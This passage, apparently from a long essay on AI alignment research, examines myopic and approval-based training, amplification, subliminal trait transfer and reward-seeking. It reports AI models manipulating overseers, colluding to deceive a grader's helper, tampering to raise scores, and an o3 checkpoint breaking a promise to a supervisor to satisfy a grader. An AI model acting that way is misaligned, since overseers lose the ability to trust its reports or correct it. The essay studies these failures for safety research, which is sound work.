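| Empty | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Training that minimises the total loss favours the empty answer. If training instead treats the tenant's letter as fixed, the answer about the deadline gets no credit for making the letter predictable. Only the first column of losses then counts for that answer, so training favours the useful answer.

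We can see the difference in the gradient. Let $f_\theta$ be the network's own letter and $T_\theta$ the target it helped to produce, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The full gradient of the loss has two terms:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\frac{df_\theta}{d\theta}}_{\text{match the target better}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}\frac{dT_\theta}{d\theta}}_{\text{make the target easier to match}}.$$

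Treating the target as fixed, which machine learning researchers call a stop-gradient, drops the second term. Christiano and colleagues did this by recording each question with its combined answer and training the network on the records. The second term could return if developers trained the whole procedure end to end, or used reinforcement learning to reward sub-answers based on how well the model's answer matched the combined one. Hubinger mentions in a footnote that a model that cared about later steps might simplify its output, making it less useful, so that the person consulting it would be easier to predict.

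Image recognition provides a close parallel. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), a network learns to describe two altered versions of the same photograph with matching lists of numbers. It could do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same list, which would be as useless as an empty answer. Training normally treats one list as a fixed target and adjusts the other. When training adjusted both and nothing else changed, the network quickly reached the lowest possible loss by giving every photograph the same list, and its accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of chance. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports a similar contrast on handwritten digits. With a fixed target, the training loss stayed higher, but the network could still tell the digits apart.

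Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* argues that ordinary supervised learning does little to reinforce making later examples easier, even when a network could do so. Suppose an answer is slightly less accurate on one example but makes a later example much easier. Training penalises the parts of the network that produced the first answer, then strengthens whichever parts take advantage of the easier example. Other parts can take advantage of it without having been penalised, so they tend to crowd out the parts that produced the first answer. Manipulation could survive if the same parts did both, but Demski considers this fragile and leaves open whether the argument can be made precise.

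### Choosing models by how later rounds turn out

Even if training credits each answer only with its own loss, developers may add an outer loop that runs several models and keeps the ones that perform best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn that behaviour. One-step training can hide an incentive that is still present, and the paper tests whether an outer loop would reveal it.

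The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
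|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more immediately, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −½ for one that always defects. Since each learner was trained only on its current reward, it should have defected, and cooperation would show that it was giving up current reward to get more later. Empty answers involve the same tradeoff, since they lower the reward by 0.1 now and raise it by 0.2 later.

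Without the outer loop, the learners almost always defected. With population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection. This happened even when the outer loop selected learners by their reward on a single step. A learner that has been cooperating earns 0 on its latest step and one that has been defecting earns −½, so selection can favour cooperation without counting later rewards.

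A second test showed the same problem in prediction. A learner predicted two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best honest guess for each was 0. But if it guessed above 0.5 for the second number, the first number became exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest guesses give an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error but removes the first number's error of 1, for a total of about 1.25. Learners trained in the ordinary way guessed honestly, while large populations of learners under selection often learned to manipulate the first number.

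Removing the outer loop didn't always help. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and set it to count only the current reward. From one specially chosen starting point, 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time. Each learner usually repeated its last action, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation, which made cooperating look more rewarding than it was. From ordinary starting points, the learners always defected.

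The team proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever competitor arrives next, so selection no longer rewards it for cooperating. In both tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level without an outer loop, although the smallest populations with the most frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

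Swapping failed as a remedy in a more realistic simulation, where learners recommended news articles and each recommendation changed what users liked and whether they came back. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further, and swapping made no noticeable difference. The researchers think the user populations had grown too different for one learner to suit them all. Because they built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it shows how selection can speed up such changes but not how large the changes are on real services.

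Developers of an amplified system would create the same incentive if they ran several chains of models and kept the one with the lowest loss after a few rounds. In the tenant's case, a chain that gives empty answers has a loss of 0.1 and beats a useful one with a loss of 0.2. The empty answers would lose if developers instead judged each chain on questions with independently known answers. The 2018 experiments contain a small example of empty answers that could raise a score. The splitting algorithm returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. The problems became harder once the network predicted at least 85% of its targets, and Christiano and colleagues left the question marks out of that count because they are easy to predict and don't show that the network has mastered the task.

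### Bad answers that confirm themselves

Fixed targets remove the incentive to make targets easy, but a chain of models can still settle on a bad answer. Call a model self-consistent if it already gives the answers that the person would give with its help:

$$X = \text{Amplify}^H(X).$$

Further training then changes nothing. When every question eventually breaks down into ones the person can answer alone, as in the parcel example, only one set of answers is self-consistent. There can be several self-consistent sets if the answer to a question depends on the model's current answer to it.

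Suppose there is a deadline, and the tenant asks three copies of the model whether there is one and goes with the majority. Each copy independently answers correctly with probability $p$, so the tenant is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, and the next model learns to be right equally often. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over five rounds. One that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%, even though no model in that chain gains anything by misleading the tenant. Models that are always right and models that are always wrong are both self-consistent, and both predict the tenant perfectly.

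The tenant can prevent this by sometimes checking the facts. If the tenant reads the lease in a fraction $c$ of cases and finds the right answer there, the next model is right with probability

$$c + (1-c)(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

With $c = 0.1$, a chain that starts out right 40% of the time now recovers, but one that starts below a third settles at one in six. Once the tenant checks more than one case in nine, every chain reaches the right answer. A modest amount of outside evidence can therefore be enough to correct the bad answer, though slightly less may not be.

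One of the 2018 tasks contained a circular question of this kind. The splitting algorithm looked for the first stop on the shortest path between two points in a network by sending the model that same question. Half the time, it also drew a random neighbouring point as an alternative answer. It checked directly whether the candidates were neighbours of the starting point, and if both were, it chose between them using the model's estimates of distance. The random candidates made it possible for a better answer to replace a bad one the model had already learned.

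Research on predictions that affect what they predict distinguishes the same two goals for training. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it minimises the expected loss on the data that its own use produces, which makes it a fixed point of retraining. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once each has influenced its own data. Stable models are the goal of training on fixed targets, and optimal models are the goal of training that gives credit through the target.

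*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods for finding optimal models, because stable ones can be far from optimal. In amplification, though, the optimal model may be worse for the user than a stable one. In the tenant's case, the model that gives empty answers has the lowest total loss, but it isn't stable, because retraining on fixed targets would teach it to give the date. Low loss also doesn't show that a model's answers are true when the tenant never checks the lease, because a model that is always wrong predicts the tenant as well as one that is always right.

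### Can models cooperate without caring about the future?

Ward and colleagues describe how two models could work together even though each cares only about the current step. In their example, the overseer's helper is supposed to criticise the learner's work, but the helper and the learner might both gain by manipulating the overseer together. Suppose each gets 3 if both join in and 1 if neither does. If only one joins in, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each model gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other does, so two models that consider only the effects of their own actions will both refuse.

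*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) analyses the case where an agent faces an exact copy of itself. Here $D$ is the agent's decision, $\tilde D$ is the policy behind it and $o$ is what the agent observes. The expression $do(D=d)$ means setting the decision to $d$ from outside, without changing its causes.

| Decision theory | What the agent maximises | Facing a copy of itself |
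|---|---|---|
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d), o]$ | Refuses |
| Evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d, o]$ | Joins in |
| Functional | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)]$ | Joins in |

An evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. A functional agent chooses a policy as if choosing for every copy at once, so it compares 3 with 1 and joins in. The functional agent's reasoning depends on what we mean by changing a policy. If we physically alter one machine, the other stays the same, so the diagram has no arrow between them. The functional agent instead imagines the shared code producing a different result everywhere it runs, which adds an arrow from its own policy to its copy's.

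Ward and colleagues apply this to a helper and a learner, which may be different models. The learner would have learned a different policy if it had been trained alongside a different helper, so there is an arrow from the helper's policy to the learner's. A helper that optimises its policy as a whole can factor in its ability to shape the learner to cooperate, even though neither model's objective extends beyond the current step.

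The argument assumes that both models have acquired goals that joint manipulation would serve, and that the helper understands how its policy is connected to the learner's. It also assumes that the helper chooses policies, whereas one-step training only compares the rewards of single actions. Ward and colleagues present joint manipulation as a possibility and give no experiment in which models did it.

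Successive models in amplification could reason the same way. An empty answer leaves the current model 0.1 worse off and its successor 0.2 better off, so if every model gives empty answers, each ends up 0.1 better off than if none did. The current model can't change what its predecessor did, but it might still give the empty answer if it thinks that models like it all choose alike.

One-step training discourages this reasoning while it continues, because the useful answer to each question always earns more reward on that question. It can't correct a model that starts reasoning this way after training ends. *IID vs Myopia* concludes that genuinely myopic behaviour requires ruling out decision theories that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, since a model could otherwise coordinate across separate decisions.

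Agents can sometimes cooperate without an unusual decision theory. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a game in which two agents get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If the agents' actions have a 50% chance of being swapped, each expects 0.5 when exactly one defects, so an agent whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too. A network that served as both helper and learner, and couldn't tell which role its answer would fill, might be in a similar position.

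### Traits that pass through clean data

A model can also pass its traits to a successor when neither gains from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an unexpected example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

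Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. Let both start from parameters $\theta_0$, and suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the network's outputs on the number lists change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

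$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher if the trait has any effect on the outputs, even if those outputs have nothing to do with animals. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to the trait, and the argument no longer applies. The argument also assumes small changes and a student that sees the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the students in the number experiments saw only sampled text.

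Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, so a shift that helps predict one model's numbers is of little use for predicting another's. The explanation also helps predict which traits will pass. In one model, adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't change its stated preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either.

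Later work shows that shared weights make transfer stronger but aren't always necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that chose the teacher's animal more readily than every control did, and how far these students typically exceeded their own controls:

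| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs. Most of the detailed experiments used very small models that had not learned to follow instructions. The strongest transfer of numbers between models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

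Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

These results matter for amplification because the successor often starts from its predecessor's weights, or is the same network at a later stage. If the earlier model has learned to flatter the tenant, some of that habit could pass to its successor through letters that contain no flattery. The path criterion doesn't cover this, because it applies only to influence that serves an objective. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could inherit a teacher's harmful tendencies from a dataset in which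 every example is safe.

The signal may weaken if a person writes the final answer in their own words, but these experiments didn't test that. In the 2018 version of amplification, a second model did most of the combining. Asking the earlier model only to reword the person's answer might not help either, because Blank and colleagues also found transfer when the teacher paraphrased text. Choosing harmless questions doesn't help much. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) concludes that the teacher determines the direction in which the student changes, while the data determine how much it changes.

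Developers who want to know what a successor has inherited therefore have to test it as well as read its training data. They may need to look for more than the trait they suspect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related preferences often grew more than the teacher's own. Results can also depend on the test's opening instructions. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model.

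## Does training that ignores the future produce an agent that ignores it?

One-step training determines what an agent is rewarded for, but not how it thinks. In a 2020 essay against myopic training, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an agent may have to plan far ahead to choose its current action well. He thought it could also learn to manipulate its overseer.

Ngo distinguished myopic training from myopic thinking, in which an agent doesn't choose actions for their long-term effects. The researchers who answered him mostly agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but they disagreed about whether the training is still worth its drawbacks.

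### Every approval function is the value of some reward

Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval an overseer gives to action $a$ in state $s$. Ngo pointed out that for any such function we can find a reward that makes $M$ the optimal action value, meaning the total an agent collects if it takes $a$ and then acts as well as possible. If $s'$ is the next state, that reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

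Suppose the tenant's assistant starts with a heap of unsorted papers. It can sort them or write the letter straight away, and the task ends when it has written the letter. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the tenant's approval converts into rewards as follows:

| State | Action | Next state | Approval | Best approval in next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | Sort | Sorted | 8 | 9 | −1 |
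| Unsorted | Write | Finished | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sorted | Write | Finished | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Sorted | Sort again | Sorted | 4 | 9 | −5 |

An assistant trained on approval sorts the papers and then writes, because sorting gets an approval of 8 and writing at once gets 5. An ordinary agent trained on the rewards in the last column adds them up. Sorting and then writing gives it $-1 + 9 = 8$, while writing at once gives it 5. Sorting a second time and then writing gives it $-5 + 9 = 4$. Every total equals the approval in the table, so the two agents behave alike.

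The ordinary agent has to look ahead because it loses a point for sorting and gains points only with the letter. The approval-trained assistant could just remember that the tenant likes sorted papers, but in an unfamiliar case it has to predict the rating. If the tenant rates actions by their expected consequences, the best way to predict the rating may be to work out those consequences. Ngo concluded that the same kinds of thinking earn high scores under both methods, so both can produce an agent that makes dangerous long-term plans.

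Alex Turner, who studies why optimal agents tend to seek power, replied that the equation alone doesn't show that an agent will seek power. Suppose every action gets a random score and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Its behaviour is also optimal for some reward, and most rewards have optimal policies that seek power, yet nobody expects a random policy to seek power. The equation may also need a reward that depends on the action itself and not only on its outcome. Any danger must therefore come from how the overseer arrives at the scores. Ngo's argument still applies to an overseer who rates actions by their expected consequences.

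The equation also assumes that the agent can't influence its training. Ngo accepted that the two methods differ if it can. An ordinary agent learns to seek out steps where it can raise its feedback, while a one-step agent learns only to raise it when it reaches such a step. He doubted that this matters much in practice. Even basic precautions make it hard to alter the code that runs the training, so an agent that managed it would have done so intentionally. He thought we should prevent that intention from forming, and he didn't expect one-step training to help much. He called this part of his case very speculative.

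### Can an overseer foresee enough without being swayed?

Ngo's practical complaint was that forecasting is hard. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary overseer can wait for the reply before giving any reward. A one-step overseer has to judge the email immediately, and must understand in advance every method they want the agent to learn. Ngo estimated that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its developers had needed to understand the merits of each move before they could train it to play that well. He granted that some forecasting is unavoidable, since nobody can wait decades to reward a plan that takes decades. He also thought one-step oversight was less of a handicap for agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories.

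His safety argument concerns an agent that writes a bestselling novel. The developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, too little to manipulate anyone, and an overseer rates each paragraph on its own. The agent plans a whole book that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. Imagining the propaganda sways them a little, so they rate the first paragraph higher. Training then strengthens the agent's habit of planning to manipulate the overseer.

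The path in the diagram is

$$a_1 \to s_1 \to \text{overseer's forecast of the book} \to \text{overseer's beliefs} \to r^A_1.$$

The later paragraphs aren't on this path, so the theorem about one-step approval still holds. The agent influences the overseer within the step, as the theorem allows, but it bases the content of that influence on a plan that covers many steps.

An overseer might predict that the book will contain propaganda without imagining it closely enough to be persuaded. Ngo answered that the propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell, so the overseer would have to study its effects. He added that an overseer who can't foresee a plan in enough detail to be manipulated also can't reward good plans that depend on such detail. To train an agent that builds rockets, for example, the overseer would have to understand why it is making a particular bolt months before the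 rocket needs it. Ngo thought engineering requires more exact foresight than persuasion does. If so, an overseer with enough foresight to train a capable agent would usually have enough to be manipulated by it.

This is the least certain step in his case. An editor can expect a novel's later chapters to argue for a cause without being persuaded by them, since they haven't been written yet. The overseer of the rocket also doesn't have to work out the bolt's purpose alone, because the agent could explain it. *MONA* permits such explanations before the overseer gives approval, but warns that they can make single-step reward hacking more likely. With an explanation, the overseer needs less foresight, but the agent also gets a chance to persuade them.

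### Small mistakes in approval and in reward

Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of *MONA*, agreed with much of this but still defended myopic training. His main reason was that small errors in a reward function can lead it to reward catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in approval seldom have that effect. Simple rewards often favour convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gaining power, because these help with almost any aim, but an overseer who rates actions would normally reject attempts to seize power.

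A small error in a reward can grow over many steps. Suppose developers replace the tenant's approval with a simple reward of 9 points for a letter based on sorted papers and nothing for sorting, but by mistake each round of sorting earns 1 point. An ordinary agent can sort twenty times, then write the letter and get 29 points. Without a deadline, it never has a reason to write. If the assistant instead acts on the tenant's ratings, and the tenant makes the same one-point mistake, sorting again is rated 5 instead of 4. Writing is still rated 9, so the assistant writes the letter.

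An ordinary agent would be just as safe if developers used Ngo's equation to convert the tenant's mistaken ratings into rewards. It would then lose 4 points instead of 5 by sorting again. In this example, the agent is safe because the overseer judges whether the action is sensible, and the length of the horizon makes no difference. Shah accepted that an ordinary agent trained on converted approval would have no incentive toward catastrophe either. He saw no point in the conversion, because the agent would have to work out again which actions deserve credit after the overseer had already done so.

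Shah's example was a program that played a boat-racing game for points and learned to go in circles instead of finishing the race. A person rating its actions would not have approved of this. Ngo countered with the example of an agent that collects berries. A reward for each berry gives the agent a reason to gain power, but so does an overseer who approves any action they expect to bring in more berries. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo answered that an equally alert designer could add a penalty for that to the reward.

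Shah and Ngo traced the disagreement to whether people can rate actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. For instance, most people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by predicting outcomes. Ngo thought such ratings work when we already know what the agent should do, but not when we want it to find new strategies. Shah responded by pointing to amplification, in which the overseer remains more capable than the agent and could have found the same strategies. Both expected the outcome to depend on how well amplification works.

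### Waiting before rating each action

To reduce the burden of forecasting, Shah suggested that the overseer wait until the agent has finished, look at everything it did, and then rate each action separately. Training would still credit each action only with its own rating. Ngo called this semi-myopia and thought it worth exploring.

He also showed what it gives up, using an example in which the agent's first ten actions work together to convince the overseer that the eleventh state is wonderful. An overseer who looks back over the whole episode will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them all. This passes credit back from the result to the actions that led to it, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. In *MONA*'s loan experiment, hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes in this way. Shah's own answer in 2020 was that an overseer worried about manipulation over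 ten actions shouldn't let ten actions pass before rating them.

### Does imitation escape the argument?

Evan Hubinger objected that Ngo's argument about manipulation doesn't apply to imitative amplification, where training scores the model only on how closely its answer matches the overseer's. The overseer may think hard about the consequences of their own answer but never judges those of the model's answer. Planning a propaganda novel wouldn't improve the model's score unless the overseer would have written the same novel.

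Ngo accepted this as reasonable, but he didn't expect imitative amplification to compete with other methods, so it would be of little use even if it escaped the argument. He also questioned how such a model would think. Reasoning like the overseer helps a model copy an overseer who pursues some goal, so he asked what in the training would favour a model that tries to match the overseer over one that has adopted the overseer's goal.

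Hubinger thought the difference mattered even though both models might score equally well. A model that tries to match an overseer will copy the overseer's quirks, while one that pursues the goal directly will drop them. He cared more about myopic thinking than myopic training because he hoped myopic thinking would prevent a model from deceiving its developers. He found it plausible that ordinary training could produce such thinking, but he didn't identify a feature of imitation that would reliably select for it, so Ngo's second question remains open.

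Abram Demski argued more generally that we can make any far-sighted method myopic by having a far-sighted system supply the ratings, so calling a method myopic guarantees little. He proposed that a useful notion of myopic training should support Shah's claim that small errors in the training signal are unlikely to cause huge errors in outcomes. Imitating a tree of humans who consult one another meets this standard if their mistakes are unrelated, but not if one wrong conclusion about human values spreads up the tree and distorts many answers.

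### What two theorems add

*MONA* includes two results that make the dispute more precise. Both build the approval from a forecast of reward. Let $v_\pi(s')$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ would go on to collect from state $s'$, and let the overseer's approval be the expected value of $v_\pi(s')$. The one-step agent then takes the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[v_\pi(s')] = Q_\pi(s,a),$$

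which is the total from taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards.

Theorem C.3 allows $\pi$ to be the optimal policy. $Q_\pi$ is then the optimal action value, and always picking the action with the highest value is optimal, so a one-step agent with ideal approval can match a perfect long-term planner. Ngo uses his equation to find the reward behind a given approval function, and the theorem applies it in reverse to build an approval function from a given reward.

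The theorem holds whether or not the reward measures what the designers want. This is how the tenant's forecast of the marks on an altered form led the one-step assistant to tamper, even though the diagram showed no incentive for it to control those marks.

In Theorem C.4, $\pi$ can be an expert who is far from perfect. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, the one-step agent then collects at least as much reward as the expert from every state. With the rewards from the sorting example, a tenant who always writes from unsorted papers earns 5, but would write a letter worth 9 if someone handed them sorted papers. The forecast after sorting is therefore 9, so sorting scores $-1 + 9 = 8$ and the assistant sorts. It does better than the tenant because the tenant can make good use of sorted papers but never sorts them.

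If the tenant would write a letter worth only 4 even from sorted papers, sorting scores $-1 + 4 = 3$, so the assistant writes at once for 5. It could have written the letter worth 9 itself, but the forecast is based on the tenant finishing the job. Ngo complained about this limitation, which is also why an agent trained this way tends to stick to plans that its overseer could complete.

An honest expert's forecast can remove the reward for a hack that needs a dishonest second step, but not for one that raises the score by itself. In *MONA*'s coding task, an expert who always writes correct programs would pass thorough tests as easily as trivial ones, so the forecast gives trivial tests no advantage. But the altered form records a 10 on Tuesday whoever writes the letter, so even an honest expert would get the extra marks, and the forecast rewards the tampering.

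It would be convenient if a shorter horizon always meant less reward and less hacking. *MONA*'s small decision problem, in which the one-step agent earned 91 points and the two-step agent −91, is a counterexample. Rewards like these would produce it:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

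A one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. A three-step agent sees the whole task and takes the upper path again. Looking further ahead is guaranteed to help only if the agent can see to the end of the task. A shorter horizon is also not always safer. If the 100 points came from tampering, the one-step agent would tamper without planning to, while the two-step agent would avoid it.

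### What do trained models come to want?

The theorems show which actions earn the most reward, but several goals can lead to the same actions. One model's goal might be to do what its user intends, and another's might be to get high scores from whatever grades its work. As long as the grader rewards what the user intends, the two models behave identically, and training has no mistake to correct in either.

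In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they change those beliefs and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

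They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. The first copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse the two. Let $p_1$ be the share of the first copy's programs that use the style its grader prefers, and $p_2$ the share of the second copy's programs that use that same style. The measure is the gap between the two in log-odds:

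$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe two parties because models infer one party's wishes from the other's. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because models often recognise such a statement as a test and choose the answer they think the tester wants.

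To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured graders.

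They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. This trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The models' choices between users, the leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

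Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but completing the task meant breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
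|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that keeping its word would make the tests fail, then made the promise and broke it. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to lie. The documents showed that it would keep its promises if it believed the grader wanted that. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

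The method also detected models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In a comparison of two coding styles, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the coding settings they tested, and they can't rule out that something in the invented documents favoured one party.

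### What this means for agents trained on approval

By this definition, an approval-directed agent is a reward-seeker, since it takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest. That is the intended design while a careful overseer is rating it. Højmark and colleagues worry about cases where nobody is rating the agent, which leaves the approval it has been following undefined, and cases where the grader is flawed, which lead the agent to pursue what looks right. An approval-trained model may also learn to seek the wrong judge's approval. In practice, a reward model often stands in for the overseer, and the late o3 checkpoint followed an automated grader against the people it was supposed to serve.

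The o3 run bears on another of Ngo's arguments, though it wasn't one-step approval training and so doesn't show what that would have produced. Ngo doubted that learning about its training would much change an agent's goals, because they would be largely set by the time it could understand that training. He noted that people who learned about evolution generally didn't adopt its aims, though some began to defend behaviour as natural. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both wrote about graders in about 30% of transcripts, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The grader's influence on the model kept growing after the model had learned what a grader was.

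A model's written reasoning may understate the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of graders in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

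### Why a way of thinking can spread without being rewarded

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tries to predict which traits reinforcement learning will make more common. The policy it trained was a simple table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions, and the reward depended only on an action's quality. Each action could also have a second trait that did not affect the reward. This trait spread when it tended to occur in good actions and declined when it tended to occur in bad ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

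The results closely followed the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If training multiplies the probability of each action by a weight $w$ and then rescales, the average level of a fixed trait $z$ changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}.$$

We can use it to restate Ngo's concern about planning. Suppose the tenant's assistant thinks through the landlord's likely replies before writing half of its drafts. The tenant gives a high mark to 60% of these planned drafts and to 40% of the others. Each round of training doubles the weight of drafts with high marks, so $\bar w = 1.5$ and the covariance is 0.05. The share of planned drafts rises from 50% to about 53% in one round and levels off at 60%, when every draft earns a high mark. The tenant never rated the planning, and training credited each draft only with its own mark. A one-step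 horizon doesn't prevent this, because the planning helps with the present rating.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They want measurements to replace the verbal arguments that have dominated this debate, such as those between Ngo and his critics. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

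A small calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a habit that suits one task starts out a thousand times as common as reasoning about the grader, both earn full reward, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever succeeded. After twenty rounds on a single task, both have doubled twenty times, so the habit is still a thousand times as common. If the twenty rounds are instead spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own habit, each habit doubles only twice. Reasoning about the grader works in every task, so it doubles twenty times and ends up about 260 times as common as any one habit. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also shows that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at first.

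These calculations assume that reasoning about the grader works equally well in every task and that practice in one task carries over fully to the others. Neither assumption depends on the horizon, so the prediction should also apply to one-step approval. Training an assistant on approval for thousands of different jobs encourages it to learn one general skill, working out what the overseer will like.

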